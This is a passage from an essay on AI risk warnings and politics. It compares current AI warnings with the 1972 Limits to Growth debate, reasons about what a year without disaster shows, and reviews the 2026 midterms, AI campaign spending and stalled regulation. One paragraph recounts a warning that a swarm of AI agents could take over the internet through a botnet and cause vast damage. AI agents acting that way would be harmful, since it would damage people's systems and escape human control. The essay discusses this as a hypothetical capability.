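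The two sides have also swapped arguments since 1972, when the people predicting disaster thought growth would run into limits and their critics replied that technology could keep improving at a compound rate. Today the people predicting disaster think AI could improve at a compound rate by helping to build better AI, while the sceptics expect it to run into limits. Pessimists Archive criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known AI pessimists, for assuming that intelligence has no diminishing returns. A reader replied that the returns probably do diminish at some point, and that what matters is whether this happens before or after AI becomes able to destroy the world.

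The reader has the stronger argument. As in the dispute between the MIT team and the Sussex group, the answer depends on actual rates of improvement. The failure of the 1972 forecasts about metals is therefore weak evidence about AI. If anything, it slightly supports the AI warnings, because those forecasts failed by underestimating technical progress.

### The price of a mistimed warning

Critics still fault *The Limits to Growth* for predicting that oil and metals would run out by 2000, though it made no such prediction. Amodei's September essay could be misremembered in a similar way. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and of doing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He was describing what a badly behaved swarm could do, and gave no probability that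 one would do it. If no such attack has happened by September 2027, few of his opponents will remember that he was describing a capability and not predicting an attack.

A year without an AI disaster is weaker evidence against the warnings than it looks. If AI carried a 10 per cent risk of a major disaster every year, the chance of five years without one would be 59 per cent, so someone who had estimated the risk correctly would probably still look wrong. Those five years should nevertheless lower confidence in the higher estimates. Someone who began by thinking yearly risks of 10 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely should, after five years without a disaster, give the 10 per cent figure a probability of about 38 per cent.

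Proposals that don't depend on a date lose less when the timing is wrong. Risk assessments and tools for slowing AI development would be worth having in 2027 or 2035. A compulsory wait loses more, because it delays useful work every time it applies, whether or not the danger is near.

The reputation of the people giving the warning also matters. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with the industry's leaders and had begun to see them as a political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic when he published his second essay, though several rivals were asking for regulation that same week. Teachers and parents may now be better messengers than chief executives.

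### The 2026 elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Yet *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both can be true, because a voter can name several major factors and would often have chosen the same party even if one of them had been absent.

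The poll question also combined AI with data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Local voters voted against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures about data centres. Those results show that people don't want the buildings nearby or don't want to pay for their electricity, but they are poor evidence that voters want to limit the speed of AI research.

Campaign groups concerned with AI spent $72.3 million, including $44.4 million from groups that favour stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the industry's groups changed tactics before the vote because of a backlash in both parties. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost. Many Republicans lost that night for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that the industry's support hurt the candidates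 it backed. Hashim argues that members of Congress will now fear the industry's money less.

Greg and Anna Brockman had given $25 million to Leading the Future, the main pro-industry network, whose backers argue that regulation entrenches big companies. Less than four weeks after the election, Greg Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's appeal for shared limits.

### What the warnings have produced

In December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. California and New York already required developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, but those laws don't limit how fast companies develop them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one developer's plan to write the state laws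 into federal law and then stop states from adding to them.

The European Union has gone furthest, but only partly because of the warnings. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any of the letters, and legislators agreed on the duties for the most capable general-purpose models during the alarm that followed ChatGPT. The Act doesn't limit the pace of progress either. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but this is well short of an agreement to slow down.

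Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. If the Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Even with the largest gains Hashim estimates, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, so the law's chances depend largely on whether Trump can be persuaded to sign.
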